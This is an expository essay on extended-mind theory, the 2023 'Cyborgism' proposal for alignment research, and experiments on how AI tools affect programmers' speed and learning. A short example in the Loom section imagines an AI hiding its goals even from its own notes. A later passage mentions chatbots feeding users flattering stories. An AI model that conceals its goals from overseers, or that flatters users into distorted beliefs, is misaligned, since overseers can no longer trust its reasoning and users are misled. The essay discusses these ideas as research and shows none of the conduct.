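- Engelbart claimed that a person and their tools perform as one system, which can solve problems the person could not solve alone. Researchers can test this by measuring what the system does.
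- The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, claimed that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Two people could agree about everything a tool does and still disagree about this, because it depends on what the word "mind" should cover.
- NicholasKees and janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, recommended a way of working. They wanted researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, to think together with language models while the human does the steering. This could be bad advice even if the other two claims are true.

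Engelbart's claim is closer to distributed cognition than to extended-mind theory. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that extended-mind theory concerns when a resource belongs to one individual's cognitive system, while distributed cognition concerns how people, artifacts, representations and practices share the work. A surgeon and an anesthesiologist, for example, perform as one system, but hardly anyone would call the anesthesiologist part of the surgeon's mind.

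There is little sign that Engelbart influenced either of the later claims. Clark and Chalmers do not list him among their references. NicholasKees and janus do not mention him, though one reader commented that their proposal was in line with his program.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but about 300 with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to move the shape into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the computer does. They thought using the implant would clearly count as thinking. They saw no important difference between the implant and the button, which does the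 same job outside the head.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers concluded that when part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. This is now known as the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers also applied their argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to the museum too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. In their view, if he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have had a different belief with the same brain.

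One objection is that someone could steal the notebook, and that Otto cannot read it in the shower. Clark and Chalmers replied that Inga cannot use her memory while asleep and may lose some of it when drunk, but nobody says her beliefs come and go. They also admitted that Otto might not have a belief in the ordinary sense. They recommended the wider sense because it explains both people's behavior in the same simple way. A reader who prefers the ordinary sense can therefore accept every fact about Otto and still reject the conclusion.

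They listed four features that make the notebook a good candidate:

1. Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the fourth condition, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. The other three are usually summarized as reliability, easy access and trust. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions for most people, though certain files on a person's own computer might qualify.

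### Whether a connection makes a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that being connected to a mind does not make a thing part of it. They joked that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. The kidneys would fail if the heart did not pump blood through them, but the heart does not filter blood. Similarly, Otto's notebook may be essential to his thinking without doing any of it.

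They also proposed a way to tell thinking from other processes. They held that thoughts have meaning of their own, unlike marks in a notebook, which have meaning only because people have agreed on what the marks stand for. Human memory also has peculiarities that a notebook lacks, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best.

Clark replied that he had never meant the pencil itself thinks. A single nerve cell does not think either, and the question for both is whether they belong to a system that does. He also pointed out that people can picture a Venn diagram in their heads. The circles have meaning only by convention, but picturing them is surely part of thinking.

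This answers the joke about the pencil but does not show that the notebook belongs to the system. The parity principle doesn't settle the matter, because a critic can reverse it and say that if looking something up outside the head is not remembering, it would not be remembering inside the head either. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, supporters of embedded cognition reject the claim that parts of the environment can literally be parts of the mind. They can still agree with Engelbart that tools greatly affect what people can think.

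### A notebook, an IDE and an AI assistant

The online shop that promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more is a concrete example for applying the four features. A programmer who needs to know the minimum order for free shipping might check a notebook where they wrote it down, jump to the rule in an IDE, or ask an AI assistant.

| Feature | Notebook | IDE | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Good if the programmer always carries it | Good at work | Usually available, but the answer can vary and the company can change the model |
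| Easy access | Find the page | One command | Ask, wait and read |
| Trust | Automatic | Automatic for finding a definition | Automatic for some users, but often unwise |
| Accepted in the past | Yes | Only if the programmer wrote or read the rule | Usually not, because the answer is new |

The notebook does well on all four. The IDE does well on the first three, but a colleague may have changed the figure to $60 overnight, and it would be odd to say that the programmer has believed the new figure since midnight. The IDE is a better example of the Tetris argument, because without it the programmer would search the code by reading and remembering.

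Trust is the hardest condition for an AI assistant to meet. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that Otto does not check the facts in his notebook, while a sensible person checks what a language model says. Careful use therefore fails the condition, and the researchers conclude that such a model is "consulted, not extended." The condition also implies, awkwardly, that an assistant would be more fully part of a careless user's mind than of a careful user's.

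According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Andy Clark argued in 2025 that generative AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind, and he called for "extended cognitive hygiene," meaning critical habits that keep the outside part from degrading the rest. Such habits are compatible with automatic trust if a person learns which kinds of answers an assistant gets right and stops checking only those. For example, they might accept its spelling corrections without thinking but verify every legal citation, in which case the assistant would be part of their mind for spelling but only a reference work for law.

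Clark and Chalmers had already allowed for something similar between people. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell had a good memory for them and recognized people for him in crowded hotel lobbies. He could rely on her completely for names without relying on her for tactics.

Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders," which they take from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders*, because an extender does not have to be trusted automatically. The term covers AI in tools that people think with, not systems that act by themselves. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends from within and what an outside process contributes. For example, a writer who accepts a suggested ending for a sentence may not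 have planned it but may recognize it as what they wanted to say.

Other critics doubt that "extension" is the right description. Loock, in *The Extracted Mind*, argues that advanced tools may take mental processes and skills out of a person. *The extended hollowed mind* warns against handing over integrative reasoning, such as combining evidence into an argument. A calculator takes over a procedure, but a language model can also take over this reasoning. A student who never does it may not learn to judge whether someone else has done it well. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, also warn that generative AI may reduce students' own mental activity. These claims are partly predictions about what happens to people, so experiments can test them, whereas no experiment could settle whether Otto has a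 belief.

The philosophical question may still have practical consequences. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism (2026)* applies this to AI companies, arguing that a company's limits on a system are better understood as interventions in cognition when users rely on it heavily enough. But if an update that removes a capability interferes with a user's mind, so does one that corrects a false answer. The fourth feature would help with this problem because it protects what a user once considered and accepted, such as saved notes, more than what a model produces next.

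### Which one extends the other

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, reversed the usual question and asked whether a language model could have something like an extended mind. They built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of his publications into passages and stored them in a database. When someone asks a question, a separate app finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model with the question. The database serves as the model's version of Otto's notebook. When the passages were short, the chatbot could even use it to answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo.

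But Otto decides to open his notebook, while Digital Andy receives whatever the app sends. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem. They concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they disagreed about how much the problem matters. An AI agent avoids the problem because the model decides when to search. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes agents as moving cognition from the model into the system around it.

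Smart and colleagues also noticed that the flow of information does not show whether the app extends the model or the model extends the app. The same question arises when a person works with an agent. Suppose an agent repairing the shop's code asks the programmer whether an order of exactly $50 should ship free, then uses the answer to continue. The programmer was available, easy to consult and trusted, and so filled the notebook's role in that exchange.

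Deciding whose thinking has been extended also requires knowing who directed the work. Engelbart's executive role accounts for this direction, which the 1998 conditions leave out.

### The case for cyborgs

NicholasKees and janus centered their proposal on direction. They published it in February 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, and credited Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company, with the word "cyborgism". They expected humanity to eventually lose control of its future to a powerful autonomous AI unless people coordinated to prevent it. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before that happened, without making it happen sooner.

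OpenAI had recently published a plan in which language models would take over more and more alignment research while people mostly supervised. NicholasKees and janus thought OpenAI was making a common mistake about new technology by putting a language model in place of a researcher, much as the first cars were carriages with an engine in place of the horse.

They also thought the plan was dangerous. The language models of the time had trouble pursuing a goal, following a long line of thought, keeping to the facts of the present and behaving consistently. A research assistant needs all of these abilities, but so does an agent that could take control away from people, so anyone who supplied them would be helping to build such an agent. The assistant would therefore do research poorly until it was close to being dangerous.

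They proposed leaving the models as they were and having a person supply what the models lacked. They preferred base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. They called them "simulators" because a base model can continue a text in almost any voice or from almost any premise. A model that often goes off on tangents is a bad assistant, but it can still help a researcher who needs one surprising idea and can discard nineteen useless ones. A model that keeps no memory beyond its current text can also approach a problem afresh, which people find hard.

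### Steering by selection

Their main example of a suitable tool was Loom, which janus built after months of experimenting with the language model GPT-3 through a text adventure game. Loom stores text as a branching tree. A researcher studying how an AI might hide its goals could use it like this:

1. The researcher writes the opening of an imaginary discussion between two experts.
2. Loom asks the model for eight different continuations, each about a paragraph long, and shows them together.
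3. Six are dull and one contradicts the opening. In the eighth, an expert suggests that an AI might hide its goals even from its own written notes. The researcher selects it and changes a few words.
4. Loom produces eight continuations of that branch, and the researcher chooses again.
5. After several rounds the discussion becomes repetitive, so the researcher goes back to an earlier paragraph and tries another branch.

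janus usually generated fewer than five continuations at a time but sometimes as many as a hundred, and rarely went more than a paragraph before choosing again. Their largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, with a longest branch of about 300. They often wrote only half a sentence or a single word and did the rest by selection.

This is close to Ashby's idea of amplifying choices. Choosing one of eight continuations supplies three bits of information. After ten such choices, the researcher has picked one path out of more than a billion without writing anything. But a paragraph contains far more than three bits, and the model supplies the rest. The researcher never sees a path the model did not generate.

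NicholasKees and janus hoped that cyborgs would make disproportionate progress on alignment by thinking in ways that neither people nor models could alone. janus's own experience supports only a smaller claim. They wrote that GPT-3 had helped them explore concepts, draft posts and stage arguments between simulated researchers, but that it was still too weak to have been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research.

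janus valued the indirect benefits more. They had written in 2020 about why models do better when they reason step by step, about two years before this was widely recognized. They thought that people who worked so closely with models would also be the best at noticing strange behavior. This is the testimony of one unusually dedicated user, who had worked intensively with GPT-3 for only about six months, and NicholasKees and janus acknowledged that much of their evidence was anecdotal.

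A Loom user rejects most of what the model writes, so Loom clearly fails the condition of automatic trust in "The Extended Mind" (1998), and by that paper's standards a person using it is not an extended mind. The long-term vision for Loom came closer to meeting those standards. It included models tuned to individual users, brain recordings that would give a model more information than typed text can, and eventually a "neocortex prosthesis," though this was labeled extremely speculative.

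### Who controls the cyborg

NicholasKees and janus wrote that in a cyborg "the human is the only one steering". In the comments, the machine learning researcher David Krueger objected that nobody knows how to tell whether someone who joins such a system is still in charge of it. He considered this the most fundamental objection. The reply was that the whole point of the proposal was to keep the human fully in control, so finding a way to tell was critical to its success. The post had already listed this as unfinished work, warning that researchers might build systems in which the human was not the source of agency.

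The reply accepts the objection and turns it into a research task. That is honest, but the proposal still relied on a distinction that nobody could yet draw precisely. Another commenter thought "the human is doing the steering" captured an important truth but was false unless qualified, because some steering also happens inside the model. In the example with eight continuations, if the model tends to make one of the two experts more persuasive, the researcher may drift toward that expert's view while choosing freely at every step.

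A rough test would be to have the same researcher pursue a goal with each of two models that have different leanings. If the conclusions were similar with both, the researcher would probably be setting the direction. If the conclusions matched each model's leanings, the researcher would be choosing among steps in a direction the model had set.

Users may not be able to tell from experience whether the digital part belongs to them. One commenter described feeling "no barrier" between their thoughts and the generated text, and warned that this left them vulnerable to being hurt by what the characters said. janus had felt this too and had designed interfaces to encourage it, because they thought a good interface should be invisible. They added that seeing several continuations side by side made each one seem more arbitrary and reduced its emotional force. An ordinary chatbot gives only one reply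 at a time, so its users lack this protection. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that a chatbot, unlike a notebook, offers endless patience and flattering stories about the user, and discusses people who build such output into their sense of reality.

### Speeding up AI in general

NicholasKees and janus worried most that their methods would help other AI researchers as much as alignment researchers, and called this the weakest link in their argument. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations, making tools that were hard to use without training, and keeping some work secret. They recognized that the better these barriers worked, the less the tools would probably help alignment research.

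They saw a second route to the same result. Most ways of making an AI tool more useful let it make some of the decisions, just as a missile is more accurate if it can correct its own course. Loom could even produce the training data for this. Each choice a researcher makes records what a person prefers at that point, and a company could train a model on thousands of these records to choose without the person.

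Another commenter doubted that cyborgism would speed things up much. The person has to read and choose at every step, so their reading speed limits the system, however fast the model writes. The commenter would have been "very surprised" by even a 50 percent improvement in the rate of research, and expected agents to do better. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the frequent choices that slow the work also keep the person in charge of it.

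### What became of the proposal

People in the field still remember cyborgism. Surveys of alignment research from November 2023, December 2024 and December 2025 all link to the post, and other links to it date from as late as April 2026. These links don't show how many researchers worked this way.

Meanwhile, AI companies trained their models to pursue goals and keep track of long tasks, which NicholasKees and janus had wanted to avoid. By August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working more hours than the people in its research organization. This weakens one of the post's arguments, because an alignment researcher who refused to build agents in 2023 might have delayed them slightly, but one who refuses to use them now mostly loses their help. The worry about control is harder to dismiss, because agents make many more decisions between human checks.

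The meaning of "merging" has also changed. NicholasKees and janus had imagined individual researchers deliberately training themselves to steer. The later *Instrumental succession* argues that a merger of human and AI is already under way, and that a few powerful people and organizations are setting its terms through commercial and technical decisions.

Part of the method, steering by selection, has close parallels in programming, though there is no evidence that they came from Loom. Litt steers this way when he discards an agent's attempt at a big change, and a programmer in Marron's proposed environment would do so by choosing between two programs. But each of these choices follows a whole piece of work, while janus chose about once a paragraph.

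## What experiments show about people working with AI

Engelbart proposed judging augmented programmers by how quickly they could build a working program and how quickly they could understand an existing one well enough to find its flaws or rebuild it. His laboratory ran a careful experiment on pointing devices but none on NLS as a whole, so nearly all the evidence on his two measures comes from people working with AI.

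Early evidence that AI speeds up writing small new programs came from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023). In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, they had programmers write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those who used GitHub Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's Codex model, finished 55.8 percent faster than the others, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that this exercise, with 95 developers, produced the most repeated productivity figure in the work it covers, and that GitHub's own researchers measured it. The exercise did not require anyone to understand a large existing program, which is the harder of Engelbart's two tests.

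### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a research group that measures what AI systems can do. In 2025 it ran a trial that came much closer to ordinary work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The trial went like this:

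1. Each developer listed real repairs and additions that the project needed, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
3. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported the time it took, including any changes that a reviewer requested.

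The developers completed 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

The screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write requests, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors have. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well. In Engelbart's terms, AI did some of the direct work but added the work of supervising it. Becker and colleagues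 caution that the trial was too small to show how much any one cause contributed to the slowdown.

The trial is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The gap between what developers believed and what happened is harder to dismiss, because so many claims about AI and productivity rely on people's own estimates of the time they save.

### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, many of whom now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported the raw results in February:

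| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Newly recruited | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, which probably also made recruiting easier. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. A trial will underestimate how much AI helps if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most.

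Agents also made working time hard to measure, since people worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of about 20 percent. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that push the estimate up and does not offer it as a best guess.

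Self-reports are much more favorable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. They estimated a 1.3-fold increase for March 2025, although METR's first trial measured a slowdown around that time in a different group of people. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

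### Comparing one model with another

Since few people will now give up AI, researchers have started comparing people who use different models. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for further training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

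That is a large gain on an existing program, and participants in this pilot could not choose tasks that suited them. But everyone had AI, so the pilot does not show how much AI helps compared with working without it. The task also had an obvious score, the running time, which a person could improve without understanding the whole script.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Hua tracked the pull requests of 297 of them. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that someone must approve and merge. Access to Fable 5 raised the share merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The developers also did not slow down without it,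 opening 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out.

The merge rate could hardly have shown a benefit, because these developers were already getting about 93 percent of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 appeared. In a sample Hua examined, authors had merged 95 percent of the changes themselves, so a merge often meant only that the author was satisfied. The number of pull requests is a better measure, but a corrected typo counts as much as a new payment system. METR's pilot is stronger evidence about speed because everyone had the same job.

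### What happened inside companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues gave randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm access to GitHub Copilot, which then mainly completed code. *One Developer Is All You Need* summarizes the result as an average gain of 26 percent among 4,867 developers, mostly from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) likewise reports that developers newer to their company gained more.

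Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. They estimate that these engineers merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted through the four months of the study. The engineers already had AI in their editors, so the increase seems to come from adding agents to those tools. But they chose whether to use agents, and those who expected to benefit may have been the first to try them.

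Another company told its developers to double their output. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), pull requests per developer rose by about 12 percent when developers started using AI and reached 1.5 times the earlier level with continued use. The company took ten months to reach its target. By then there were more changes than people could review, and the company had shifted much of the reviewing to automated tools.

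A study of 718 firms suggests that this problem is common. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted AI at different times, using records up to March 2026:

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more | 30% more |
| Saved changes to code | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more | 23% more |
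| Completed tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

All three increases in code were statistically significant for agents, but only the increase in saved changes was significant for assistants. Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12 percent in completed work after firms adopted agents. They found no sign that the tasks had become larger. But code review took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for revision.

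Engelbart would probably not have been surprised, because these firms had sped up one step while the next still depended on the same reviewers. A firm that reorganized its reviewing might get more finished software from the same agents, though Chen and Stratton did not test this.

### Why the results differ

How much AI helps developers depends partly on how well they know the project. A newcomer spends hours finding out where things are and how the programming language works, which AI can often explain in seconds, but someone who has maintained the project for five years already knows this. The code also matters, because an old program has many hidden requirements, often unwritten, while a small program written from scratch has few. Becker and colleagues thought the slowdown they measured was compatible with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

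The models changed a great deal between these studies, from Codex, which suggested a few lines at a time, to Fable 5, which can carry out long tasks. Averaging the results is therefore risky, because a number that combined the 55.8 percent speed-up with the 19 percent slowdown would describe neither tool.

The choice of measure may matter as much as any of these. In METR's first trial, tasks done with AI took longer but contained 47 percent more lines of code per hour of work that developers had forecast. A company that measured productivity by lines of code would have reported a big improvement. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 indicators of productivity across the studies they reviewed, while a typical study used only five. They conclude that AI assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not allow a simple, universal conclusion.

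### Whether the pair beats its better half

Most of these studies test only whether people do better with AI than without it, not whether the pair also beats the AI working alone.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone applied this stricter test in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis. They combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and that yielded 370 separate results. To compare such different tasks, they used a standardized difference:

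*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores

The average *g* was −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so a person and an AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. If the better one averages 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the pair would average 67.7.

Whether combining people with AI helped depended on the task and on which of the two was stronger to begin with. Pairs tended to do worse than the better partner alone when making decisions, and did significantly better when creating something, such as a text or an image. People have to be good at a task to tell when to overrule the AI. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In another, people recognized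 fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they managed only 69 percent.

The meta-analysis is dated because its experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before coding agents and nearly all of the models people use today. Tong's review describes a similar pattern, but probably takes it from the same meta-analysis, so the review is weak evidence that the pattern still holds.

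METR's first trial fits the pattern poorly. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to some of the same projects, but tended to leave out required tests or documentation. The developers were therefore better at the work than the AI, and if the pattern from the bird photographs held, they should have gained from working with it. Instead they took longer, and the quality of their work was about the same. A person can check an AI's suggestion about a bird in a moment, but checking a change to a million-line codebase can take longer than writing it. An experiment that scores only accuracy doesn't measure that time.

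### Chess with computers

People have worked with steadily improving machines for longer in chess than in programming. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The computers had made up for the weaker player's mistakes in calculation.

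In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and computers compete in any combination. Two amateurs from the United States, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their method and their skill at getting the programs to examine a position deeply and deciding which program to trust. This is one of the better real examples of Engelbart's theory, because methodology and training made up for less native ability at chess.

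The advantage did not last, because chess programs improved until a person who overruled the best of them usually made the move worse. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, almost every game is now a draw. The amateurs' skill in 2005 was largely in knowing where the programs went wrong, so it mattered less as the programs made fewer mistakes.

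Nobody ran a controlled trial of any of this, and chess is an unusually neat case because its rules define winning. Once a program chooses better moves, a person has little left to decide. In programming, a person still has to decide what the software should do. Chess suggests that the human share of carrying out a well-defined task can shrink to almost nothing within a couple of decades, but it is a poor guide to how long people will be needed to define the task.

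### Learning and skill

If people's main contribution becomes judging and directing, it matters whether working with AI leaves them able to do so. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had 52 programmers, most of them junior, learn Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant running on GPT-4o. Afterward, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent. The group with the assistant finished the coding about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

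Some people who used the assistant still learned well. Those who asked it conceptual questions, requested explanations along with code, or asked about code it had just written averaged 65 percent or more. Those who handed over the coding, relied on it more and more, or had it fix one error after another averaged below 40 percent. Only a few people followed each pattern, and they chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so more capable or curious programmers may have chosen the patterns with higher averages.

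Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand a program they have just made. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to see all of it. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add new features, with only the chatbot available to both groups.

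The agent group finished the original page faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap researchers conventionally call large. When students had to extend their pages, the agent group did only slightly better, and that was because they began with better code. Among students whose first pages were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

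Habits mattered here too. The rows below overlap, because a student could use the agent in more than one way:

| What students did with the agent | Students | Average score on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted edits automatically by sending another request | 6 | 61.5% |
| Asked it to explain the code | 6 | 63.5% |
| Copied the instructions into a request | 25 | 65.4% |
| Restated the instructions in terms of code | 9 | 74.3% |
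| Accepted edits one file at a time | 7 | 77.7% |

Even the students who went file by file did not reach the chatbot group's average. They had also scored higher on a test of background knowledge than those who accepted edits automatically (71.4 percent against 60.3 percent), so their habits may account for only part of the difference between the two groups. Students who asked for explanations scored poorly, whereas in Shen and Tamkin's experiment explanations were associated with good scores. There were six students in this group, so the result could be chance, or perhaps they asked because they were already lost.

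The students knew they understood less with the agent but still preferred it. One rarely reviewed its work, despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

Other classroom research shows a similar but weaker pattern. Osborn, in *AI Didn’t Make Programming Easier. It Just Made It Differently Difficult*, cites a meta-analysis by Alanazi and colleagues in which AI tools improved students' performance and efficiency but brought only small and unstable gains in learning. Students in a course may have more time and reason to study than volunteers in a single session, which could explain why learning improved slightly rather than declined.

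### Performance with the tool and ability without it

A person can produce better work with AI while becoming less able to do the same work alone. Engelbart's theory concerns performance with the tool, since the H-LAM/T system includes the artifacts, so low scores on a quiz taken without AI do not refute it. Someone who does sums on paper and forgets how to do them mentally has lost an ability but may still be a more effective bookkeeper.

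These results would matter to Engelbart if they showed that people understood less while they had the tool. Balepur and colleagues come closest to showing this, but some of their questions asked students to recall which elements or functions their code contained, which a programmer can look up in an editor. The agent group did worse on every type of question except the one that asked what would happen if part of the code changed. Predicting the effect of a change is a large part of repairing a program, so the loss of the kind of understanding Engelbart cared about may be smaller than the overall scores suggest.

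What people can do without AI still matters. The users who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could switch to another strong model, but someone working on confidential code may not be allowed to use any. Programmers also use their own knowledge to judge what AI gives them, and the experiments on learning suggest that beginners who hand the coding to AI acquire less of that knowledge.

Researchers could use Engelbart's second measure to test performance and understanding together. They could recruit people who had built a program either with an agent or mostly by hand, plant a fault in each program, and let everyone use the agent to find it. They would time the repair, then ask each person to explain what caused the fault and what else in the program the same mistake might affect.

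## The choice between augmenting and automating

Many accounts of computing describe automation as the aim of AI and augmentation as a rival aim that Engelbart championed. Economists and computer scientists have used this contrast to argue about what kinds of AI systems companies should build.

### Engelbart and the AI researchers

Research on augmenting people and research on automating their work were less separate than the usual history suggests. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical version, in which two camps developed separately until recently. One began with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organizers hoped to describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The other ran from Ashby through Licklider to Engelbart. But Ashby's thermostat worked unattended, and Licklider expected the partnership of people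 and computers to be an interim stage. Licklider also funded both kinds of research when he ran ARPA's computing office.

In 1962 Engelbart hoped to borrow from AI. In the program he sent to Bush, he cited the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, John McCarthy's "Programs with Common Sense" and Marvin Minsky's "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". He valued this research for its problem-solving methods, even though they were for "totally man-made systems". The General Problem Solver, for example, compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. A person could work the same way while a computer kept track of the remaining differences. Engelbart also wanted people with a background in AI on his staff, and in his October 1962 report he listed AI among the fields to draw on.

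Engelbart's group worked near two artificial intelligence laboratories. In 1966 another SRI group, under Charles Rosen, began building Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own way around a set of rooms. ARPA funded both Shakey and NLS, and the robot's first computer was an SDS 940, the same model that ran NLS. McCarthy directed Stanford's AI laboratory a few miles away. He had been one of the first to argue for time-sharing, which Engelbart needed to give each member of his group a display. Jeff Rulifson, who explained the NLS software in the 1968 demonstration, later helped SRI's AI researchers design QA4, a language for writing programs that reason.

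The Shakey and NLS groups did have different aims. Shakey succeeded when it crossed a room without help, while NLS was useful only when a person worked with it. But later writers made the difference look more like a feud. The journalist John Markoff, for instance, built much of his 2015 book *Machines of Loving Grace* around the contrast between McCarthy and Engelbart.

In a popular anecdote, Minsky tells Engelbart that AI researchers are going to make machines intelligent, and even conscious. Engelbart asks what they are going to do for people. People usually repeat the story without a first-hand account from either man. It may be true, but it is poor evidence of what Engelbart thought in 1962, when he cited Minsky as a guide for his own work.

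### The case for steering AI toward augmentation

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known modern case for augmentation in "The Turing Trap" (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes by imitating a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson argued that researchers who aim to imitate people tend to build substitutes for workers, and he saw two problems with this.

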